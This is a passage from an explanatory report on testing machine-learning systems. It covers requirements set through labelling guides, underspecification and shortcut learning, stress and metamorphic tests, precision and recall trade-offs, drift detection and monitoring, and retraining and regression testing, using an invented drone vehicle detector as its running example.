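Here f is the model, xᵢ is the i-th of N examples, and yᵢ is its label. The developer has to express most requirements through this formula. The examples set the scope, so a collection without snow contains no requirement to work in snow. The labels define correctness. Class frequencies set the priorities, because the formula averages over examples. If 90% of the vehicles are cars and 1% are buses, and all errors count equally, then cutting the error rate on cars by one percentage point improves the average as much as cutting it on buses by 90 points. The cost function determines how much each kind of error counts. The most common one for classifiers depends only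 on how much probability the model gives to the right label. For a given probability of "bus", the result is therefore the same whether the model favours "van" or "truck" instead, even if one of those mistakes matters far more to the operators.

Engineers of safety-critical software usually trace each written requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so a reviewer can find out which requirement any line of code serves. A learned model can't be traced this way. Each training example can change millions of parameters, and each parameter reflects many examples, so a reviewer cannot identify the parameters that implement "find vehicles at dusk". Lanus and colleagues list requirements and functionality that come from data among the features unique to AI. Testers can still trace a requirement to a labelling rule, the images it applies to, and the test cases that check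 it. This trace shows whether developers tried to teach the model to find vehicles at dusk, but not whether the model learned to do so.

The labelling guide is therefore the closest thing many models have to a specification, and it's often a poor one. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about labelling for automated driving. One interviewee pointed out that labellers interpret the instruction to mark "only visible parts" in different ways. It was also unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Companies keep their guides under version control, but one interviewee said the labelling rules are mostly defined ad hoc and evolve as the data come in. If a rule changes halfway through labelling and nobody relabels the earlier images, the model learns from two conflicting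 specifications.

Longer guides do not necessarily help. One expert quoted in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) complained of 140-page guidelines, while another had worked with rules that never defined which pedestrians were "relevant". The causes are partly commercial. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the trouble Swedish car firms had in specifying data and labels to deficits in the relationships between companies and a lack of good measures of data quality. Interviews like these show that practitioners know the problem, but they do not measure how often it causes failures on the road.

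### What the data leave open

Even with a perfect labelling guide, several rules may fit every example. Suppose every truck in the invented collection is longer than every van and has a visible gap behind the cab. A model that relies on length and a model that relies on the gap will get the same test score, but they will classify a short truck differently.

D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, define underspecification as the gap between the requirements that developers have in mind and those that the training process enforces. Their blog post summarises *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), in which they and their colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same data. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting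 parameters and the order of the examples. All 50 scored about 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test. On pixelated, blurred and otherwise corrupted versions of the images, some scores varied by orders of magnitude more than on the clean ones, and a model's result on one corruption was a poor guide to its result on another. The pattern was similar when they started from a larger model already trained on 300 million images.

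The same thing happened in medical models. The accuracy of eye disease classifiers varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. For skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but accuracy for particular skin types varied. In models that predict acute kidney injury, the seed affected how much the model relied on the patient's physiology and how much on the hospital's routines. A buyer who looked only at the standard score would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another.

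Those models are old, but the problem persists in recent experiments. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measured ambiguity, the share of test examples on which models of similar accuracy give conflicting answers, and found values of up to about 50%. Ambiguity can be this high even when every model is accurate. Two models that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of examples, but in a large set of models, the share on which any of them disagree can be much higher.

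Small differences in test scores are also less meaningful than they look. According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), which deals with medical imaging, variation of only 1% between seeds means that one method must beat another by more than three percentage points to be confidently called better. A lead of about one point is not enough, even with a larger test set.

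Testers can use disagreement between models to choose what to examine. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that can distinguish between two models that fit the data equally well. Testers of the invented detector could apply the idea informally by training it twice, running both versions on unlabelled field footage, and paying people to label only the images on which the versions disagree.

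Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) instead try to remove the disagreement. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, they propose correcting labels that no good model can reproduce, using a validation set to fix local biases, and reconciling pairs of models that disagree. This should make individual predictions less arbitrary, but it cannot add a requirement that is missing from the labels. For example, if the validation labels omit vehicles that are mostly hidden, the reconciled detectors will all miss them.

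### When the data support the wrong rule

Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns a rule that the data support but nobody intended. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers compared chest scans of Covid patients with a common set of scans from people without the disease, all of whom were children. The resulting models learned to distinguish adults from children. Similarly, a skin cancer classifier can learn to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions.

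Retraining the model with another seed may not expose a shortcut. When the training data don't determine how to classify an input, retrained copies tend to classify it differently, and testers can see the disagreement. But if almost all the diseased scans come from adults and almost all the healthy ones from children, and age is easier to recognise than the disease, every copy may learn to detect age. More scans from the same two sources would only strengthen the pattern. Testers need scans for which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, such as those of healthy adults.

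The 2020 underspecification paper describes three kinds of stress test that can help with both problems. Testers can score the model separately on each subgroup, score it on shifted data such as images from a new camera, or change one feature of an input and see how the output changes. For each test, someone has to decide what the model should do, which means writing down more of the requirements.

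### Writing more of it down

According to Dietterich's *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), traditional safety engineers begin with the system's scope and operational domain, then break the domain into scenarios. Developers of driving systems already do much of this. The 19 practitioners from five companies interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) struggled to specify requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and operational domains instead. They also had difficulty detecting when a vehicle had left its domain.

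A definition of the domain should therefore come with a requirement for what the system does outside it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The designers had chosen not to alert the safety driver when the vision system struggled to identify a possible threat, and the car could not detect that its driver was distracted. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) treats alerting the driver and detecting distraction as requirements that the designers failed to identify. If the invented detector's training data contain no snow, an equivalent requirement might be to warn the operator whenever the drone flies over it.

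The labelling guide deserves the same review as any other specification, and the reviewers should include people who will use the system. A simple check is to have two labellers and two drone operators label the same 100 difficult images. If the labellers disagree with each other, the guide is ambiguous. If they agree with each other but not with the operators, the rule is clear but wrong. Standard measures of agreement between labellers catch only the first problem, since labellers who all skip mostly hidden vehicles agree perfectly. Reviewing the guide early also saves money. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees said that fixing errors caused by tight labelling budgets had cost three times as much as labelling properly in the first place.

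Performance floors for subgroups counteract the priorities that class frequencies set. A buyer might require 96% reliability in every terrain as well as 99% overall. Showing 96% reliability at 95% confidence takes 74 trials without a failure. If operators fly over four terrains equally often, 299 failure-free trials spread evenly over those terrains therefore support both claims. The same floor for mostly hidden vehicles would take 74 more trials, ideally with vehicles that the testers parked themselves. Floors for all 144 combinations would again take thousands of trials, so the buyer has to decide which subgroups matter most.

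### If a person can see it

Human performance is a natural standard for machine vision, but it is hard to turn into a test. The Department of Defense warns that a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous because it could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak or typical performance.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, avoid much of this ambiguity by using people only to decide how much image degradation a model must tolerate. They showed pictures to about 2,000 participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether the picture contained a car. Some pictures had one of eight alterations, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. Hu and colleagues measured the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1:

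Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of how much of the original picture's information remains after an alteration. Δᵥ is 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the picture. The threshold is the point at which people's accuracy drops significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. Up to that threshold, the model must be at least as accurate as it is on the unaltered pictures. A second version of the requirement compares the model's answers before and after the alteration, so it needs no labels.

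None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements at 95% confidence. Many of the shortfalls were tiny. With added noise, for example, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. But on smaller, low-resolution pictures, one model lost eight points when the contrast changed. The two versions of the requirement also measured different things. On compressed pictures, one model ranked second of seven for keeping its accuracy but last for giving consistent answers. The models are old, but a later study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), concluded that the gap between people and neural networks was larger than earlier tests had detected, especially for blur.

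Because this method compares a model with itself, a poor model can pass by being equally poor on altered pictures. The limits also apply to only one kind of image. For frost, the low-resolution pictures gave a limit of 0.61 instead of 0.84, so overhead drone images would need their own experiment. None of the eight alterations hides part of an object, so the invented detector could pass them all and still miss every vehicle that is mostly under trees.

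### Metamorphic tests

Metamorphic tests can fill that gap. The tester states how the output should change, or stay the same, when someone alters the input in a particular way. The correct answer for the altered image then follows from the original, and nobody has to label it again. Here are four tests for the invented detector:

| Change to the image | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
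|---|---|---|
| Shift the view by 50 pixels | Same vehicle type, with its position shifted by 50 pixels | Sensitivity to where the vehicle appears |
| Paint out the vehicle and fill in the ground | No report | Reliance on the background, which is a shortcut |
| Paste in a second vehicle | One more report | Trouble separating nearby vehicles |
| Cover a truck with foliage, a little at a time | Same type for as long as operators can recognise it | A labelling rule that excluded hidden vehicles |

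In the last test, a detector that learned the half-hidden rule would probably stop reporting the truck at around 50% cover. The tester would see this even without knowing the rule existed.

A model can pass some of these tests by being consistently wrong. A model that calls every vehicle a car will report the same type after any shift, so testers still need ordinary accuracy scores. Edited images can also mislead, because a model may react to the unnatural edge of a pasted tree instead of to the missing part of the truck. Testers should confirm an important failure with a real truck under a real tree. Hu and colleagues provide evidence, which metamorphic tests often lack, about how large an alteration can be before it is unfair to expect the same answer.

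### Whether the score matches the mission

A model can satisfy every labelling rule and still pursue the wrong balance of errors. Suppose the testers cut field footage from the invented drone into 10,000 image tiles, of which 100 contain one vehicle each. Accuracy is the share of tiles that the model judges correctly. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, and recall is the share of the vehicles that it finds:

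precision = true reports / (true reports + false alarms)

recall = true reports / (true reports + misses)

| Model | True reports | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.00% | Undefined | 0% |
| Cautious | 60 | 40 | 5 | 99.55% | 92% | 60% |
| Eager | 95 | 5 | 300 | 96.95% | 24% | 95% |

The model that never reports anything has higher accuracy than the one that finds 95 of the 100 vehicles. Recall alone is no better as a target, because a model that reports a vehicle in every tile has 100% recall and 1% precision.

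The choice between the cautious and the eager model depends on the mission. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak et al., 2022) discusses a similar overhead vehicle detector. In reconnaissance, which is short and urgent, false alarms could overwhelm the user. In longer-term surveillance, users have time to dismiss false alarms, and misses are the greater concern. With the numbers above, the eager model is better if a miss is more than about 8.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

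Developers can make the system account for the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does k units, and let p be the model's probability that a tile contains a vehicle. The expected harm is 1 − p if the system reports a vehicle and kp if it doesn't, so it should report whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + k). If k is 20, the threshold is 4.8%, compared with 50% when both errors are equally harmful. This works only if the model's probabilities match how often tiles contain vehicles, and Turri and colleagues note that developers often leave confidence scores unverified. Changing the threshold also can't make the model find mostly hidden vehicles if it learned in training to assign them a probability near zero.

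The training objective may be a poor proxy for the goal. Turri and colleagues describe how Facebook used time on the platform and interactions with posts to measure social connection, and how its algorithm learned to show people posts that upset or angered them. In reinforcement learning, where the objective may score a whole sequence of actions, the Department of Defense considers the process for choosing that objective as important as the handling of data is in supervised learning.

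### The case for partial requirements

Hu and colleagues acknowledge a problem with all these remedies, which is that developers use machine learning because they cannot specify the task clearly. If someone could define exactly what a van is, a programmer could implement the definition without training a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise observes that precise mathematical language does not capture what designers intend for many tasks.

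Engineers can know a great deal about correct outputs even when there are good reasons not to demand a complete specification. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe tests of six video models on road scenes against 243 logical rules, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At every confidence threshold tested, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule. Some of the training labels also broke the rules, for instance by marking a vehicle as both approaching and moving away. Reviewers could have found those errors before training.

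Giunchiglia and colleagues' medical example needs only one rule, that a person's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than their risk within five. They used health records from UK Biobank, a large British study, to train separate models for each period from one to ten years. With logistic regression and random forests, about 20% of patients received at least one prediction that broke the rule. With neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the figure was over 99%. The random forests had the lowest standard performance score at five years but the fewest violations, so checking the rule revealed a problem that the score did not.

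These percentages count contradictions and do not measure harm. Giunchiglia and colleagues accept that the inconsistent diabetes predictions would probably have little direct effect on patients, and a surrounding system might correct an impossible traffic light before the car acts on it. But the rules are easy to check and need no labels, so they are worth writing even when most of the task is hard to define. There is still no settled way to decide which rules to write. In August 2026 *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) described a systematic process for working out the requirements of machine learning systems as something the field still needed. Until such a process exists, testers should pair any list of prohibitions with a minimum recall, because a detector can satisfy every prohibition by reporting nothing.

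## Changes in data and models after testing

A detector that meets every requirement on the day of its test may not meet them a year later. Its accuracy in use depends on three things, any of which can change:

accuracy = Σₓ P(x) × P(y = f(x) | x)

Here x is an input, y is the correct output for it, and f is the model. P(x) is how often x occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct output for x. The formula averages the model's chance of being right about each input, giving more weight to common inputs.

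Data drift is a change in P(x), concept drift is a change in P(y|x), and model drift is a change in f. A condition that was missing from the training data all along is a gap rather than drift, though drift often exposes such gaps.

### Two ways to lose accuracy without touching the model

Suppose an early version of the invented detector correctly identifies the vehicle type in 92% of day images (counting dusk as day) and 55% of night images. In testing, 5% of the images come from night flights. The operators then fly more at night, and the share of night images rises to 30%.

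| Light | Accuracy | Share during testing | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 92% | 95% | 70% | 0.076 |
| Night | 55% | 5% | 30% | 0.448 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 0.524 |

Overall accuracy was (0.95 × 92%) + (0.05 × 55%), or about 90%. It is now (0.70 × 92%) + (0.30 × 55%), or about 81%, even though the model and its accuracy on each kind of image have not changed.

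The last column calculates the population stability index, a common measure of how far a distribution has moved:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The sum over the categories, here day and night, is 0.52, and a common rule treats anything above 0.2 as a significant shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes this threshold as an industry habit with no theoretical basis or known error rate. The index measures only the size of a shift, not whether it improves or reduces accuracy. Swapping the old and new shares gives the same result, so if night flights fell from 30% to 5%, the index would again be 0.52, although accuracy would rise from 81% to 90%.

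Now suppose that the flights stay the same but the operators' headquarters changes a rule. Covered pickups, which the labelling guide counted as trucks, now count as cars. They make up 8% of the vehicles, and the detector reports 90% of them as trucks and the rest as vans. Those truck reports used to be right and are now wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to about 83%. This is concept drift. The images have not changed, so the index is 0, and no other comparison of old and new images would reveal the problem.

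Some changes fall into both categories. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changes but each kind of case looks the same as before. Its example is seasonal flu. If buses became more common under the invented drone, more of the images would show buses, which is data drift. A blurred shape that could be a van or a bus would also be more likely to be a bus, which is a change in P(y|x).

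Sources also use different terminology. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) defines concept drift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, which includes data drift, whereas Dolin and colleagues use the term only when P(x) stays fixed. The use of "model drift" is even less consistent. Lanus and colleagues use it when discussing systems that learn in service, where f itself changes. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* uses it for performance lost because of new scanners, staining methods or patient populations, even if nobody has altered the model. A contract that requires a supplier to correct "model drift" should therefore define the term.

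### A risk score in the pandemic

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to estimate each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The score was trained on records from 2016 and went into use in January 2019. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the original formula to 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. Among patients in the top tenth by risk, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which corresponded to about 18,288 more false positives. The share did not decline significantly between 2016 and 2018. It fell with the 2019 and 2020 scores, as the pandemic began and spread.

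The score always flags about a tenth of patients, but the share of all patients with one of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Even if the score had still caught 48% of the patients with these outcomes, the hit rate among flagged patients would have dropped to 14.4%. Almost all of the decline therefore came from the outcomes becoming rarer, and very little from the score ranking patients less well.

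The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the actual rate of hospital stays and deaths fell by a fifth. Anyone monitoring only the average prediction would have missed this change, which suggests concept drift. There was also data drift, with marked shifts in 19 of the inputs, including telehealth use and office visits. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the score without the inputs they suspected, its performance declined just as much.

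Such declines are common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but cautions that this does not mean 91% of pathology tools will get worse.

### Four ways to detect drift

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | What causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution tests | Earlier and recent inputs | Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged; changes in features that nobody measures | Small samples; many tests at once; harmless changes, such as seasons |
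| Confidence monitoring | The model's probabilities, and labelled data to calibrate them | Confident mistakes, including much concept drift | Inputs that lower confidence but not accuracy |
| Delayed labels | Correct answers for a sample of real cases | Failures before the labels arrive; failures in small subgroups | Labelling mistakes; unrepresentative samples |
| Control charts | A regular series of measurements and a stable baseline | Anything the charted measure does not reflect | Many charts at once; ordinary seasonal variation |

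Distribution tests check whether a window of recent images differs from a reference sample, such as the original test images. The tester first reduces each image to numbers, such as its brightness or the outputs of a vision model's inner layers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the samples on one of these numbers. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each sample that lies below that value, then uses the largest gap between the two shares. Maximum mean discrepancy compares many numbers at once. Another method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier succeeds, that is evidence that the inputs differ.

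Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often five detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh drew daily samples from a fixed set of census records for 30 simulated days. With 50 records a day, the population stability index exceeded 0.2 on all 30 days. It did so on an average of 12.2 days with 150 records, 1.6 days with 200, and none with 300 or more. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test never averaged more than 0.4 days with false alarms. It was also the most sensitive when Singh shifted people's ages, detecting drift on up to 90% of the days it occurred. Maximum mean discrepancy raised few false alarms but detected almost no drift with its default settings.

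The index is unreliable for small samples because random variation always pushes it above zero. With ten categories and a large reference sample, its average value when nothing has changed is roughly nine divided by the number of new examples. That is 0.18 for 50 examples, which is close to the alarm level, and 0.045 for 200. With only two categories, such as day and night, the average is about 0.02 for 50 examples, so using fewer categories can make the index more useful when data are scarce.

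Running many tests also creates false alarms. If a team tests 14 independent features every day and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it will get at least one false alarm on 51% of days. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes real drift harder to detect. Singh reports both effects, but the study's detailed tables list identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction, so the study is weak evidence about the size of the trade-off.

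The choice of window matters as much as the choice of test. Suppose the share of night flights rises steadily from 5% to 30% over a year. The average is about 11% in the first half of the year and 24% in the second, so comparing the two halves gives an index of 0.11, too low to raise an alarm. Comparing each month with the one before gives about 0.01. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue from examples like this that perceived drift depends on the windows and may not match the real change. A tester's natural reference is the data used in the last accepted test, because the tester needs to know whether those results still apply.

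Solozobov's experiment with 590,540 online payments shows the limits of monitoring without labels. A combined monitor detected every case in which noise distorted the inputs, with or without altered labels. However, a case counted as detected if it differed from an otherwise identical run without drift, which no operator has. In another scenario, Solozobov left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more fraudulent payments as legitimate, until the fraud rate had fallen to 0.2%. Every label-free signal kept the value it had without drift. The design guaranteed this result, since neither the inputs nor the model had changed, but it shows clearly why tuning label-free signals cannot make them detect this kind of change.

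**Confidence monitoring.** Most classifiers give a probability with each answer. If those probabilities are accurate, their average over unlabelled images estimates the share of correct answers. Developers first calibrate the model by adjusting its probabilities until their average matches the measured accuracy on labelled data. If the invented detector's average confidence is 92% by day and 55% by night, the estimate will fall to 81% along with the real accuracy.

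Estimates of accuracy based on a model's average confidence can fail when the model is well calibrated overall but badly calibrated at night. If average confidence is 90% on both day and night images, it can match the original test result, but the estimate will stay at 90% after a shift to night images, whatever the real accuracy on those images. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with real accuracy across 197 shifts in three image-classification tasks. The average error of four existing methods ranged from 4.4 to 10.4 percentage points. Calibrating each class separately reduced the range to 2.9 to 9.8 points. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes, the average error was 27 points with the existing methods and about 22 with separate calibration.

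Accuracy fell nine points, from 90% to 81%, so an estimate that is off by nine points might miss the fall entirely or make it look twice as large. Confidence can still help people choose some images to check, but it should not replace measured accuracy, especially after concept drift. After the rule changed, the detector would be just as confident that covered pickups are trucks as it was before.

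Once the correct labels for a sample of real cases are available, testers can check accuracy directly by counting the errors. Suppose they label 100 random images and raise an alarm if the detector gets at least 16 wrong. If its accuracy is still 90%, there is a 4% chance of a false alarm. If its accuracy has dropped to 81%, they will detect the drop about four times in five. Detecting a drop of only two points with similar reliability takes roughly 1,500 images. Dolin and colleagues recommend deciding in advance the smallest decline that matters, then testing whether the real decline exceeds it. This avoids alarms about changes that are statistically significant but too small to matter.

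The difficulty is getting the labels. Card fraud may go undetected for weeks, and the veterans' outcomes took 90 days. Solozobov calls this interval the blind period. Many published detection methods do not allow for it, and *When Does Oversampling Help?* criticises the ones it reviews for assuming that labels arrive immediately. Nobody may ever learn what a drone flew over unless testers arrange to find out.

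Automation can also remove a source of labels. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that when radiologists no longer read certain scans, hospitals lose the audits that compare two readers' reports. It suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the scans that the AI called normal. Operators of the invented detector could similarly check a sample of the images in which it reported nothing, because checking only its reports would reveal false alarms but no missed vehicles.

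**Control charts.** A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that the measurement should rarely cross by chance. If testers label 100 images a week and the usual error rate is 10%, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or three percentage points. The limits are usually set three standard deviations from the average, here at 1% and 19%. If the true error rate rose to 19%, the measured rate would cross the upper limit in a little under half of weeks, so the team would probably notice within two or three weeks. If the true rate rose to only 13%, the measured rate would cross that limit in about 3% of weeks.

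A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better for small, lasting declines. Each week it adds the amount by which the error rate exceeds a reference value, and it resets to zero if the total becomes negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − r)

Here eₜ is the error rate in week t and r is the reference value. If r is 11.5% and the alarm level is 12 points, an error rate of 13% adds 1.5 points a week on average and triggers an alarm after about eight weeks. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several uses of these charts for medical AI.

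For normally distributed measurements, control limits at three standard deviations produce a false alarm about once in 370 points. A team with 20 independent weekly charts should therefore expect a false alarm about every 18 weeks. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, apply similar process-control methods to unlabelled data and report greater statistical power than earlier methods when computing is limited. Without labels, though, a chart cannot detect a change that affects neither the inputs nor the model's outputs.

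Charts can also reveal faults outside the model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly runs of two algorithms fell to zero. In one case, technologists had renamed a type of scan, so the routing software stopped sending those images to the algorithm. In the other, a change in technical architecture had broken the routing. An accuracy monitor would have had no new results to measure in either case. A third chart showed a sudden rise in use, caused by one new user clicking on the wrong algorithm's results.

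### Whether to retrain without waiting for an alarm

If detecting drift is unreliable, developers could instead retrain at regular intervals. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared this strategy with retraining when drift is detected, using 11 streams of data that included electricity prices, weather and insect sensor readings. Models that were never retrained were often far less accurate. On one stream, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) was 14% accurate when trained only on the first 100 examples, and 81% accurate when regularly retrained on all the data so far.

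An adaptive random forest was the strongest method with built-in drift detection. It had the best median rank of all the methods when it could update after every example. But when it received labels in batches, as the simpler methods did, a forest regularly retrained on all past data beat it on eight of the 11 streams, and one that used only recent data beat it on the other three.

This is good evidence for regular retraining where labels are plentiful, as they were in all these experiments. Detection can still be useful to testers, however. The experiments compared strategies by prediction accuracy, but a tester also needs to know whether the last test results still apply to the system. Regular retraining makes that harder to know because it keeps replacing the system the tester measured.

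### What survives a retraining

The old test scores describe f, not the retrained model, f′. How much they reveal about f′ depends on how often the two versions disagree:

|accuracy(f′) − accuracy(f)| ≤ P(f′(x) ≠ f(x))

The accuracies of the old and new versions cannot differ by more than the rate at which the versions disagree, because when they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. Suppose the old detector is right on 90% of current field images and the new one gives a different answer on 3% of them. Apart from sampling error, the new one must be right on between 87% and 93%, and labelling only the images on which they disagree shows where in that range. The bound is less useful when the required accuracy is high. If 299 successes supported a claim of 99% for the old version, 3% disagreement supports a claim of only 96% for the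 new one.

Testers also run a regression suite, a fixed collection of test cases, on every new version. In conventional software, a test that used to pass and now fails usually indicates a new fault. Learned models tend to change some answers with every retraining, so rejecting a version for any new error would block nearly all updates. But relying on the total score alone can hide serious new errors. If the old detector gets 900 of 1,000 images right and the new one gets 910, the new version might have fixed 50 errors and introduced 40. If 30 of the new errors involve buses at dusk, operators may be worse off.

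A practical rule is to allow no new errors on a short list of critical cases, set minimum scores for important subgroups, and limit the number of new errors elsewhere. Testers should add failures found in service to the test suite, so that they don't recur unnoticed in later versions.

The test suite also goes out of date. After the rule about covered pickups changes, the suite's labels are wrong and a correct model will fail. After night flights increase, a suite with 5% night images gives too little weight to night conditions. Developers can also overfit models to a suite they have seen many times. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation by the US defence department's digital and AI office, advises testers to save some data for future use because they will almost certainly get the first split between training and test data wrong. It also recommends connecting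 test tools to the software that trains and stores models, so that test plans run automatically and testers can trace each result to a particular model.

Whether to retrain a model after an alarm depends on what caused the alarm. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as one option after people have found the cause, and asks for version control, a responsible approver and a rollback plan for every update. If the cause is a dirty lens, the fix is to clean the lens rather than retrain the model. After the shift to night flying, retraining the invented detector with more night images would probably help. After the change in the rule about pickups, developers must relabel the old images before retraining, or the model will learn the old rule again.

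### Matching the test schedule to the system

Lanus and colleagues match schedules to the way a system changes, as part of their TRAITES framework for planning tests by risk.

| System | When to test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Static: developers build it, test it and put it into service | Once, at the end of development | The method assumes no further changes |
| Periodically updated | At fixed intervals, such as nightly after retraining | If tests are less frequent than updates, testers miss faults |
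| Learns in service | Almost continuously, when set criteria trigger a test | Testing after every input is impossible, and monitoring needs a baseline and a long enough history |

Suppose the developer updates the hypothetical detector every week but the testers examine it every four weeks. Three of every four versions then go into service untested. A fault introduced by the first update after a test can remain for three weeks before the next test. If another update removes the fault before then, it may never appear in the test records, even though it affected real flights. The simplest remedy is to test every update, with a short suite for routine updates and a longer one at regular intervals.

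For a detector that learns during flights, testers can keep a frozen copy of the last accepted version and run it and the current version on the same images. If the two disagree on more than 2% of images, for example, the system could stop learning and return to the frozen copy until testers have run the full test suite. Comparing today's model with yesterday's would miss slow changes, since a disagreement of 0.1% a day could add up to 3% in a month. Agents that accumulate memory can change in a similar way even if their parameters stay the same.

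A single test is enough for a static model only if its surroundings are static too. The invented detector's accuracy fell by nine points because of night flying, even though the model had not been updated. Static systems therefore need at least some monitoring of inputs and occasional labelled samples, with a new test when either shows a significant change. Buyers also need to know whether the model is static. If they hold the model file, they can compare its digital fingerprint with that of the tested version. If a supplier runs the model remotely, buyers can submit the same inputs every day and look for changes in the answers, although some models' answers vary even when the model has not changed.

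### Monitoring in practice

The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller et al., March 2026) found wide agreement that monitoring after deployment is necessary but little agreement on how to do it. It drew on 87 papers and three workshops with over 250 participants in total. The report divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society.

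For the first category, the main barriers included the difficulty of detecting drift, a lack of reliable correct answers for comparison, and the cost of tracking performance over long periods. Participants also lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for action. They had trouble keeping up with rapid releases from vendors, and some did not know what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. How often to monitor and what should trigger a new evaluation remained open questions. The report collects the views of people who work on these problems, with a focus on generative AI. It does not measure how often monitoring fails or which methods work best.

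Formal plans for surveillance after deployment may be rare even in regulated fields. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had one.

A significant change to a medical device ordinarily requires a new submission to the FDA before the changed version can go on sale. Since 2022, the law has also let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

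Under the agency's December 2024 guidance for AI devices, the manufacturer must describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing part covers the data for retraining and evaluation and the criteria a new version must meet. The device must keep its intended use, and significant changes outside the plan still need a new submission.

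A buyer could put similar terms in a contract for the invented detector. The contract might let the developer retrain it on new images from the four agreed terrains if each version passes the regression suite, meets a minimum score on fresh night images and comes with a tested way to restore the previous version. Adding a fifth vehicle type would require a new approval. Such a plan means the approving authority need not repeat its review for every update, but someone still has to test each version. The plan also covers only changes the developer chooses to make, so the operators would still need to monitor how the detector is used to find out that they now fly at night six times as often as before.

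## Opaque models and the search for the cause of a fault

When a monitor or a user reports a failure, engineers have to find the fault that caused it before they can choose a remedy. Suppose the invented drone also carries conventional mapping software, which sometimes places vehicles on the wrong side of the road. A programmer reproduces the failure by rerunning the recorded inputs, then switches off parts of the program until the error disappears, and finds a line that rounds a coordinate too early. The programmer corrects the line, then reruns the failed case and the regression suite. The programmer can also tell from the line which other coordinates it rounds wrongly, and so knows how far the fault extends without testing every location.

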